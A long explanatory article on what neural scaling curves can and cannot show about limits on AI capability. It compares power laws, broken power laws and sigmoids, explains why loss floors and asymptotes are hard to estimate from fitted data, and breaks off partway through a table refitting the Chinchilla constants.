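# What scaling curves can and cannot say about the limits of AI capability

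## What is a scaling curve, and what would count as a ceiling?

A scaling curve is a formula fitted to measurements of how AI systems improve with model size, data, computing power or time. Developers use these curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Many of the formulas contain an asymptote, a value that the curve approaches but never passes as its input grows without limit. Whether that value is a limit on AI itself, as people often assume, depends on what the curve measures.

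### Training and loss

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the program that cuts text into tokens is called the tokeniser. N usually stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data.

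Pretraining is the long first stage of building such a model. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps. The parameters start at random values. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, a score called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true text more probable. Most of pretraining consists of repeating this prediction and adjustment over a huge body of text.

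The loss (also cross-entropy or log-perplexity) is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word is one token and that the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", "like" a probability of 1/2 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 1/4 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.39 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

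Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Scores are comparable only if the text and the way it is split into tokens stay the same, because a tokeniser with longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share and reported OpenAI's own measurements. These cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on one dataset from the company's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

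Developers train models further after pretraining, and much of this training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. OpenAI's loss figures describe the base model before those later stages, so they leave out whatever the stages add, which can be a great deal. The figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer.

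The last quantity is compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND for a single pass through the data.

### Fitting a curve

To find out how loss depends on scale, researchers train many models that differ in N and D and keep the rest of the training recipe the same: the architecture, data mix, objective, optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and numerical precision. They record each model's final loss, choose a formula with a few unknown constants, and find the values of those constants that fit the measurements best. Using the fitted formula beyond the range of the measured models is extrapolation.

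The best-known formula of this kind comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss floor, or irreducible loss, which remains when N and D both go to infinity. Hoffmann and colleagues meant it to represent the entropy of the text, which is its average unpredictability. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even the best model of that size falls short of an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens and seeing each about once. The exponents determine how fast these two terms shrink. Ten times the parameters reduces the first term to 46%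 of its previous value, and ten times the data reduces the second to 52%, while E stays the same.

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with about the same compute. For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.05, a data penalty of 0.25, and a total loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives penalties of 0.08 and 0.16, and a total of about 1.94. The formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller model because Gopher was far shorter of data than of parameters.

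In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly with parameters, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. This gave developers reason to expect that larger models would keep getting better. The paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Models of 175 to 530 billion parameters followed, most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also beat Gopher on nearly every other evaluation.

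The exact constants are less reliable than the general result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the data, disputes the confidence intervals that the DeepMind group reported. No accepted theory requires the formula to have this shape. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model that holds over a large but finite range.

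### Why a floor bends the line

The curves of Kaplan and colleagues had no E in them. They were pure power laws, such as L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant. In a pure power law each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the loss heads towards zero. Adding a floor changes the picture, as a made-up example shows:

| Scale | Pure power law | The same curve plus a floor of 2 |
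|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Researchers usually plot such numbers on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The middle column halves at every step, so it forms a straight line. In the right-hand column the successive ratios are 0.60, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.83, so each drop is smaller than the one before and the line bends towards the horizontal.

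If L = kN^(−α), then log L = log k − α log N, which is a straight line with slope −α. If L = E + kN^(−α), the slope on the same log-log plot is −α(L − E)/L. When L is far above the floor E, the fraction (L − E)/L is close to 1 and the curve looks like a pure power law. As L approaches E, the fraction and the slope both go to 0. Subtracting E from every loss would make the line straight again, but that requires knowing E.

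Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving the floor out of a fit can also understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. This probably explains much of the gap between Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34. With unlimited data, the Hoffmann formula has a log-log slope of about −0.11 at 100 million parameters, −0.06 at one billion and −0.03 at ten billion. Kaplan's largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, and a straight line with slope −0.076 approximates the gently bending curve fairly well in that region. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different text and counted parameters differently. Still, formulas that match closely over the measured range can give completely different predictions at infinite scale.

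Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign in their data that their straight lines were levelling off, but wrote that they eventually had to, because natural language has non-zero entropy.

### Four things called a ceiling

When people say that AI is approaching a ceiling, they may mean the floor of a loss curve. Loss measures prediction error, so a floor under the loss is a ceiling on prediction. The floor is measured in nats per token and applies only to one kind of text and one tokeniser. Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4, so even a predictor that reached it would on average be as unsure as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. The figure describes next-token prediction on DeepMind's text collection, not performance on tasks that a person might want done.

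A test's maximum score is another, much simpler kind of ceiling, since nobody can get more than 100% of the questions right. OpenAI's newer models have reached this limit several times. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists three scores that it describes as at the ceiling: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores unfamiliar environments; and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The people who wrote the questions set this ceiling, and a model that could solve much harder problems would get the same marks.

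A ceiling can also mean the best result that a given training recipe can reach at any scale. This limit depends on what is held fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues write the floor of a curve over model size as E_D, with a subscript, because its value changes with the amount of data. In the Hoffmann formula, if the data stays at Gopher's 300 billion tokens while the model grows without limit, the loss levels off at about 1.94. That is a real asymptote, and it is roughly the loss that the same formula gives for Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more text. Architecture can also affect the limit. Kaplan and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most language models since, with the older LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well but could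 not match the Transformers further in, so a curve fitted only to LSTMs would not have shown what Transformers could achieve.

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that no further scaling of a stated kind would exceed. The kind has to be stated because "no larger model trained on today's text will do better" is a much weaker claim than "no AI will ever do better." The strongest form of ceiling is a limit on what AI can do with any data, method or amount of compute. People usually care about this form when they ask whether AI is approaching a limit, but it has no natural unit and no experiment measures it directly.

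The inference in question is that a loss floor, a test maximum or the limit of a recipe implies a capability ceiling. A version of it is almost as old as the curves. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their power laws, if extended far enough, contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that this crossing marks the point where Transformer language models "reach maximal performance". By performance they meant loss, and they called the numbers highly uncertain. They also warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Without those qualifications, the conjecture becomes a forecast of how capable language models can get.

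A scaling curve alone cannot establish a limit on AI capability. A loss floor implies such a limit only if ability stops improving when prediction does, and if reinforcement learning or some other later stage cannot improve it further. A maximum test score implies one only if nothing worth doing is harder than the test. The limit of a training recipe is a limit on AI only if nobody finds a better recipe.

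## How do power laws, broken power laws and sigmoids differ?

The formula researchers choose for a scaling curve limits the shapes the curve can take outside the measured range, and so helps determine its asymptote. The usual choices are a power law, a broken power law and a sigmoid.

### What each formula does at its two ends

In the table, x is the quantity being scaled up, such as parameters, data or compute (C). The result y may be a loss or error rate, which should fall, and R is a score, which should rise. The other letters are constants.

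| Form | Formula | As scale shrinks to zero | As scale grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | y = bx^(−c) | infinity | 0 |
| Power law with a floor | y = a + bx^(−c) | infinity | a |
| Broken power law with one break | y = a + bx^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1·f1) | infinity, or a + b if c0 = 0 | a, if c0 + c1 is positive |
| Sigmoid in log compute | R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B) | R0 | A |
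| Straight line in log compute | R = R0 + k·log(C/Cref) | minus infinity | infinity |

Both kinds of unbroken power law fail at small scale, because they predict an infinite loss for a model with no parameters or no training. An untrained model that gives equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has a finite loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. Developers who only want to predict the loss of large models can avoid this problem by leaving the smallest ones out of the fit. The problem is harder to avoid with test scores, because small models often do no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, and a power law has no flat stretch at the start.

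Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula, borrowed from astrophysics. On log-log axes it looks like several straight segments joined by bends, once the constant a has been subtracted. With n breaks the formula is

y = a + bx^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1·f1) · … · (1 + (x/dn)^(1/fn))^(−cn·fn)

The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c0 sets the slope of the first segment. Each bracket adds one break. When x is far below d1, the first bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above d1, the bracket is approximately (x/d1)^(−c1), so the curve is steeper by c1. The constant f1 sets how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp corner. If c0 is 0.1 and c1 is 0.2, a tenfold increase in scale reduces the error above a to 79% of its previous value when x is well below the break, and to 50%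 when x is well above it. With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor.

A negative c1 makes the curve flatter after the break, or turns it upwards. The formula can therefore describe double descent, in which error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as models grow. A negative c1 can also keep the curve from approaching a, which Caballero and colleagues describe as the limit on how far y can improve. The curve approaches a only if all the slopes add up to more than zero. If they add up to exactly zero, the curve levels off short of a, and if their sum is negative, the error grows without limit.

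The sigmoid in the table comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which fits it to the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning goes on. R0 is the score at the start, A is the asymptote, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain. B sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times if B is 1 and nine times if B is 2. Other analysts fit sigmoids with the date in place of log compute.

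The S shape depends on the logarithmic axis. On a linear compute axis, a sigmoid with B of 1 or less has no slow start, and its gains per unit of compute shrink from the beginning. The same curve can appear to take off on a log plot because each step along the axis multiplies compute by a constant factor, even though each extra point takes more compute than the last.

### A sigmoid is a broken power law with one break

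The two formulas look unrelated, but a little algebra turns one into the other. Let u = (C/Cmid)^B, so that the fraction in the sigmoid is 1/(1 + 1/u). This equals u/(1 + u), or 1 − 1/(1 + u), and the sigmoid becomes

R = A − (A − R0)/(1 + (C/Cmid)^B)

Now take the broken power law with one break, make its first segment flat (c0 = 0), and require that c1·f1 = 1. What remains is

y = a + b/(1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))

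These are the same curve, with a = A, b = R0 − A, d1 = Cmid and c1 = 1/f1 = B. The constant b is negative here because the score rises. Caballero and colleagues recommend the same value of b, the score from random guessing minus a, for any curve that begins flat.

The requirement that c1·f1 = 1 makes the sigmoid less flexible than a general broken power law, which has one constant for the sharpness of the bend and another for the slope after it. In a sigmoid, B sets both, so on a log axis the upper half of the curve is the lower half rotated 180 degrees. Someone who has seen only the lower half can use this symmetry to estimate the upper half, provided the symmetry is real. If a model improves quickly at first and then levels off slowly, a sigmoid fitted to the early part will probably put the asymptote too low.

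Near the top, the sigmoid turns into a power law. Khatri and colleagues show that when C is much larger than Cmid, the formula is approximately

R = A − D/C^B, where D = (A − R0)·Cmid^B

This is a power law with a ceiling in place of a floor. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the remaining gap to A by 10^(−B), just as it shrinks the gap between a loss curve and its floor by a constant factor. Sigmoids and power laws with a floor or ceiling therefore level off in the same way. They differ in the early part of the curve, and this affects where each fit places the limit.

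### The same points, different limits

Three invented curves illustrate how much the choice of function can matter. They all pass through 50% at 1,000 units of compute and have the same slope at that point when compute is on a log axis. With C as compute, the sigmoid is 20 + 60/(1 + (1,000/C)^0.5) and the power law is 100 − 50·(1,000/C)^0.15. The straight line gains 17.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

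| Compute | Sigmoid | Power law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 41% | 40% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 78% | 82% | 102% |
| Limit | 80% | 100% | none |

From 300 to 10,000 units, the curves stay within three points of one another. On a test of 300 questions, chance alone commonly shifts a score of about 50% by that much. The straight line is clearly distinguishable by 100,000 units and then predicts an impossible score. The sigmoid and the power law are still less than a point apart at 100,000 units, more than 300 times the compute of the first row, although the sigmoid has a limit of 80% and the power law approaches 100%.

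In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics problems and once on mathematics plus some coding problems. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of each run. Both curves fit those steps very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which brought the total compute to almost twice that of the first 200 steps. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the line overshot its average score while the sigmoid predicted it better.

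The quality of the early fits did not distinguish the two cases. Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this. In a simplified model where training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work, they prove that both formulas closely approximate the improvement over a limited range. The error grows with the square of the range and stays under 1% while the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. The proof therefore supports using either curve for short-range prediction, but it doesn't support the sigmoid's asymptote or the line's lack of one.

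Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid to a power law partly because its estimate of the asymptote depended less on the range of data they fitted. They fitted both curves to two ranges of their longest run. The sigmoid's asymptote was 0.645 for both ranges, while the power law's was 1.0 for one and 0.74 for the other. They also had a practical reason, which is that a power law fits only above some minimum compute. Fitting one therefore means discarding early measurements, and reinforcement learning runs have few to spare.

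### Why expect a power law at all?

If several formulas fit, a good theory of learning might show which is right. Most explanations of power laws start from the data. Natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones, and a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, which is called Zipf's law.

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) extend it from words to everything a model might learn. They treat a task as an endless list of separate patterns, ranked from most to least common, in which pattern k occurs with probability proportional to k^(−z) for some z greater than 1. They assume that a model learns common patterns before rare ones, so at any point in its development it has learned nearly all the patterns ranked before some frontier K and almost none beyond it. The remaining loss is the combined probability of all the patterns beyond the frontier,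 which is proportional to K^(−(z−1)). If K grows as a power of some resource, the loss falls as a power law.

How fast K grows depends on the resource. With D training examples, pattern k appears about D·k^(−z) times, ignoring a constant factor. A model cannot learn a pattern that never appears, so the frontier lies roughly where this number drops to one, at K = D^(1/z). The remaining loss is then proportional to D^(−(z−1)/z). For z = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so ten times the data cuts the remaining loss to 46% of its previous value. The frontier moves more slowly with training steps, because rare patterns appear less often and the model learns less from each appearance. For the same z, the theory predicts an exponent of about 1/6, so ten times the steps cuts the remaining loss to 68%. For model size N, the researchers assume that K grows as a power of N, with an exponent no greater than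 1.

This explanation depends on the long tail of rare patterns. If frequencies fell exponentially with rank, a model would soon learn almost everything useful and the curve would flatten. With a power-law tail, there is always something useful left to learn, but each further portion takes several times more data than the last. Under this theory, the data exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured would correspond to a z of about 1.39.

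Zou and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial classification task with 1,000 tokens. They varied z from 1.3 to 2.1, and the measured slopes closely matched the predictions. Because they had built the Zipf distribution into the task, the experiment confirms that the mathematics works when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether language behaves like a list of independent patterns.

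The theory describes L − E, the part of the loss that learning can remove, and takes the floor, E, as given rather than predicting it. Even if the theory is exactly right about the slope, E could have any value, including zero. The theory also treats the slope as a property of the data, which developers can change. Zou and colleagues suggest that removing some of the rare material from a dataset, or changing the order of training, could make the curve steeper.

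*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling curve in several steps, with explicit assumptions at each. It starts from word frequencies and derives how vocabulary grows with the length of a text (Heaps' law), then how the entropy of a block of text grows with the block's length (Hilberg's hypothesis), and finally how loss depends on data, parameters and compute. If entropy follows a power law, the loss curve does too. The paper does not explain why the entropy of natural language should follow one. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect power laws over a wide range, but where the curve ends still has to be estimated from the fit.

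### How well do broken power laws predict?

A formula with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues point out, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. They tested how well each formula extrapolated by fitting it to the smaller-scale measurements and comparing its predictions with larger-scale ones they had held back. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest also holding back the largest few of the fitting points and keeping the number that predicts those best.

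Their main test used a collection of scaling data that Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai had published in 2022. The broken power law competed with four other formulas: the pure power law, the power law with a floor, a version with an extra constant for a delayed start, and the formula that Alabdulmohsin's team had proposed. That last one runs between a floor E and the random-guessing level L0:

(y − E)/(L0 − y)^q = bx^(−c)

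If q is 1, solving for y gives the sigmoid again, now as a falling curve. The broken power law is the only one of the five that can fall, rise and then fall again.

The vision half of the test had 72 cases. Image models of six designs and sizes had trained on growing portions of a large dataset and then learned new categories from 5, 10 or 25 examples each. The broken power law gave the best prediction in 69.44% of cases, and the formula with q came second with 13.89%. The language half had 20 cases, drawn from machine translation, language modelling and a benchmark of varied tasks. The broken power law was best in 75% of them, and no other formula was best in more than 10%.

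The size of the broken power law's advantage depended on what the curve measured. For models learning ImageNet categories from ten examples, its typical error was often several times smaller than the best rival's. For the loss of language models, most of the improvement came from adding a floor to the pure power law, which cut the prediction error by a factor of 10 to 22 on the five curves. Adding a break as well usually made little further difference, and on two of the five curves a simpler formula did better than the broken power law. Breaks are therefore mainly useful for task performance, where chance-level scores and sudden improvements are common.

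On several sets of few-shot results from Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the formula had larger errors than the pure power law. Caballero and colleagues attribute such failures to fitting data that stopped near or before a break, with too few points to tell a real bend from noise. Noise is a particular problem when model size is the variable. They used the published results of GPT-3, which came in eight sizes, to predict the largest model's performance from the other seven. This worked on some tasks, but on many others the results varied too much for seven points to be enough.

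### Keeping loss between a floor and a baseline

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, started from the opposite problem. Hoffmann's formula for loss fits large training runs well but gives absurd answers at the edges, such as infinite loss when there is no data. They replaced it with

L = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every outcome the same probability. It is the 10.37 nats of the earlier example, and it can be calculated from the vocabulary size rather than fitted. h measures how far the model is from ideal. Its three terms represent too few parameters (N), too little training (T, the number of examples seen, counting repeats) and overfitting, in which a model memorises its D distinct examples at the expense of general patterns. The loss is close to L0 when h is very large and approaches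 E as h shrinks to zero.

If only one quantity limits the model, the curve is again a sigmoid, and so a broken power law with one break. Large language models are near the bottom of this curve. Hoffmann's formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94 and a floor of 1.69, so Chinchilla has covered about 97% of the distance from 10.37, the loss of an untrained model, to the floor (h is about 0.03). At that point, the sigmoid and a plain power law with the same constants differ by less than 0.01 nats, so the power law can be very accurate for trained models even though it is wrong for untrained ones.

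Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of training runs. Four sets were their own and covered handwritten digits, small photographs, a physics simulation and short children's stories. The other five came from published language-model experiments, including Hoffmann's. They tested each set twice, once holding back the runs with the most compute and once holding back those with the most distinct data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the highest-compute runs in the Hoffmann data, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for Hoffmann's own formula. One of the two exceptions was predicting to higher compute on the stories, where a formula designed for repeated data had less than half its error. The other was predicting to larger datasets on the digits, where it was narrowly beaten.

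The broken power law did badly in this comparison, with errors up to about 20 times larger on one of the language-model sets. This is weak evidence about broken power laws in general, because Bryant and Liu fitted them as a function of a single combined quantity, even though parameters, data and training length varied separately in the runs. A curve in one variable can't represent the separate effects of all three, whatever its shape.

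With a fixed amount of data, the loss in Hoffmann's formula levels off as models grow without limit. In Bryant and Liu's formula, the overfitting term keeps growing with N, so beyond some best size the loss rises again, eventually to L0. They found such a best size in their digit experiment, at around 250,000 parameters with 60,000 training images. In other fits the effect is tiny or absent. The exponent γ was 0.000 for the physics simulation and 0.013 for the Hoffmann data, where a tenfold larger model increases the overfitting term by only 3%. The return to L0 and Hoffmann's plateau are therefore both mostly consequences of how the formulas were written.

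The exact shape of the S is also partly a matter of convenience. Bryant and Liu found that 1 − e^(−h) performed about as well as h/(1 + h), even though it approaches the baseline much faster. The predictions are good, but the floor is still uncertain. Refitting the Hoffmann data with the new formula moves it from 1.69 to 1.46, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.88.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

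The main objection to flexible formulas is that they can describe a break only once it has begun to show in the data. For example, at half the scale where a single break with c1 = 1 occurs, a gradual break (f1 = 1) already makes the distance between the curve and its asymptote a third smaller than it would be without the break, which a careful fit may detect. A sharp break (f1 = 0.1) makes it only 0.01% smaller. Ordinary measurement noise hides that difference, so curves with and without the break fit equally well.

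Caballero and colleagues tested how well a broken power law predicts performance beyond a break, using a small Transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. They trained it on datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size on their main plot. Performance improved slowly until the training set had about 415 examples and then much faster. The broken power law predicted the later part of the curve well, but only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. To check whether noise was the cause, the researchers repeated the test with noise-free data generated from the fitted formula. They still needed points up to 415, practically at the break.

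"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" concludes that a sharp enough break limits how early anyone can predict the curve, even with unlimited training runs. It adds that no current method can extrapolate past another sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. The paper also calls it fairly likely that some variant of the broken power law is the true form of neural scaling. These claims are compatible because the formula might describe every finished curve correctly and still not show, partway along, how many breaks are left.

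In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this uncertainty. They trained a neural network on many artificial scaling curves, some with breaks, to predict a range of likely continuations instead of a single line. They note that a flat stretch may mean either that the model has finished improving or that its error is about to drop sharply. They also criticise the broken power law for continuing a final upward segment forever, when error that rises with scale usually comes back down.

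But their method does not anticipate unseen breaks in a falling curve either. If the last segment of an artificial curve was falling, they allowed no further breaks in the part to be predicted. They judged such breaks too hard to foresee, since almost anything could happen, and feared that allowing for them would make the predictions too vague to be useful. The resulting ranges cover uncertainty about how the present trend will continue, but not about whether it will.

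A break beyond the fitted data can make the curve steeper or flatter. If it steepens, a ceiling calculated from the earlier data will be too low, and if it flattens, a forecast of steady growth will be too high. Neither change is visible in the fitted points, so confidence that the trend will hold has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system learns or similar curves that developers have followed further.

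## Can the data pin down an asymptote?

Even if researchers knew the right formula for a scaling curve and knew no breaks lay ahead, they would still have to estimate its constants from a limited number of imperfect measurements. The asymptote is usually the hardest constant to estimate, because it describes the curve at scales where nobody has trained a model.

### Two floors for the same runs

Imagine a set of training runs whose compute, C, goes from 1 to 1,000 in some unit. Two curves fit their losses about equally well:

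L = 1.00 + 2.00·C^(−0.100)

L = 1.25 + 1.75·C^(−0.122)

| Compute | Curve with a floor of 1.00 | Curve with a floor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.589 | 2.571 |
| 100 | 2.262 | 2.248 |
| 1,000 | 2.002 | 2.003 |
| 10,000 | 1.796 | 1.819 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.502 | 1.574 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.252 | 1.390 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Over the measured range the curves are never more than about 0.02 apart, less than 1% of the loss, but their floors differ by 0.25. A developer planning a run of 10,000 units of compute could use either. The choice matters much more for long-range forecasts. The first curve reaches a loss of 1.3 at about 170 million units, while the second reaches it at 4.5 trillion and never falls to 1.2.

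The floor and the exponent trade off against each other. A higher floor leaves less loss for the power-law term to account for, so that term has to shrink faster to match the same measurements. A little calculus shows what the data would need to contain to separate the two. Let x = ln C, and let R = kC^(−α) be the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Plotted against x, the curve has a slope of −αR and a curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) of α²R. The square of the slope divided by the curvature is therefore R, which means that

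E = L − slope²/curvature

In the middle of the measured range, at about 32 units, the two curves have nearly the same height, and their slopes agree to within about 1%. Their curvatures are 0.0142 and 0.0171, and this small difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between their floors. For the first curve, a 10% error in the curvature alone moves the estimated floor by about 0.13.

The curves are almost straight on this axis, so their curvature is hard to measure. A straight line joining the ends of the first curve passes only 0.085 above its middle, and for the second curve the distance is 0.103. Determining which floor is right requires measuring that bend accurately.

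Suppose the first curve is the true one, ten runs are evenly spaced on the log axis, and each loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of the fitted floor is then about 0.15, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.3. Widening the range reduces this error much more than adding runs does, because the bend grows roughly with the square of the range's width on the log axis, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Ten runs spread over six orders of magnitude would reduce the standard error to about 0.04. Matching that within the original three orders of magnitude would take about 140 runs.

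The answer also depends on how much weight each run gets. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared errors, so one badly trained model can shift the whole curve. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less severely. Giving the largest runs more weight makes sense if the formula is least accurate for small models. But the small runs supply much of the range of scales, so an analyst who mostly ignores them is in effect fitting a narrower range.

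When model size and data both vary, the runs also have to differ in their ratio of data to parameters. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, and Hoffmann's formula becomes E + A/N^α + (B/20^β)/N^β. If the exponents are equal, the last two terms merge and the data determine only their sum. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds numerically that, as the exponents approach each other, the condition number grows as the inverse sixth power of the gap between them. The condition number is a standard measure of how strongly small errors in the data affect the answer, and halving the gap makes it 64 times larger. The runs that are informative about the floor itself, Bryant and Liu note, are those with many parameters, much data and long training all at once, and these are also the most expensive.

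### An S-curve seen from below

Curves that rise towards a ceiling have a more severe form of the same problem. Take the logistic curve, the standard sigmoid for change over time:

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and r is the growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is far larger than 1. Dropping the 1 gives

y ≈ K·e^(r(t − t0)) = (K·e^(−r·t0))·e^(rt)

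Well before its midpoint t0, a logistic curve with ceiling K and growth rate r is approximately exponential, with y ≈ K·e^(r(t−t0)). Early measurements determine r from how fast y grows, and the product K·e^(−r·t0) from its height. They don't determine K, because any ceiling gives the same product if the midpoint moves to compensate. If K is m times larger, the midpoint only has to be ln(m)/r later.

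For a quantity that doubles every year, a ceiling ten times higher delays the midpoint by only 3.3 years. The next table compares a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 13.3, and an exponential, which has no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
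| 4 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 14 | 94 | 615 | 1,600 |

The logistic curve is below the exponential by exactly the fraction y/K. At 2% of the ceiling the gap is 2%, which ordinary measurement error would hide, and fitting a slightly lower growth rate can remove part of it. The first four years of data alone therefore can't support a forecast of either a ceiling of 100 or endless doubling.

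The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fit to reinforcement learning also has this form, with ln C in place of t and B in place of r. Measurements far below Cmid determine B and the ratio (A − R0)/Cmid^B, but not the ceiling A. Once a run has passed its midpoint, the slowdown is large enough to measure, but the estimate of A still depends on the curve being symmetrical.

### Refitting Chinchilla

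The best-known estimate of a loss floor, Hoffmann's 1.69, changed when other researchers checked it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed data for 245 of DeepMind's training runs from a published plot that showed each run's loss as a colour, which let them recover each loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and very little data for their size, and fitted Hoffmann's formula to the other 240.

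| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
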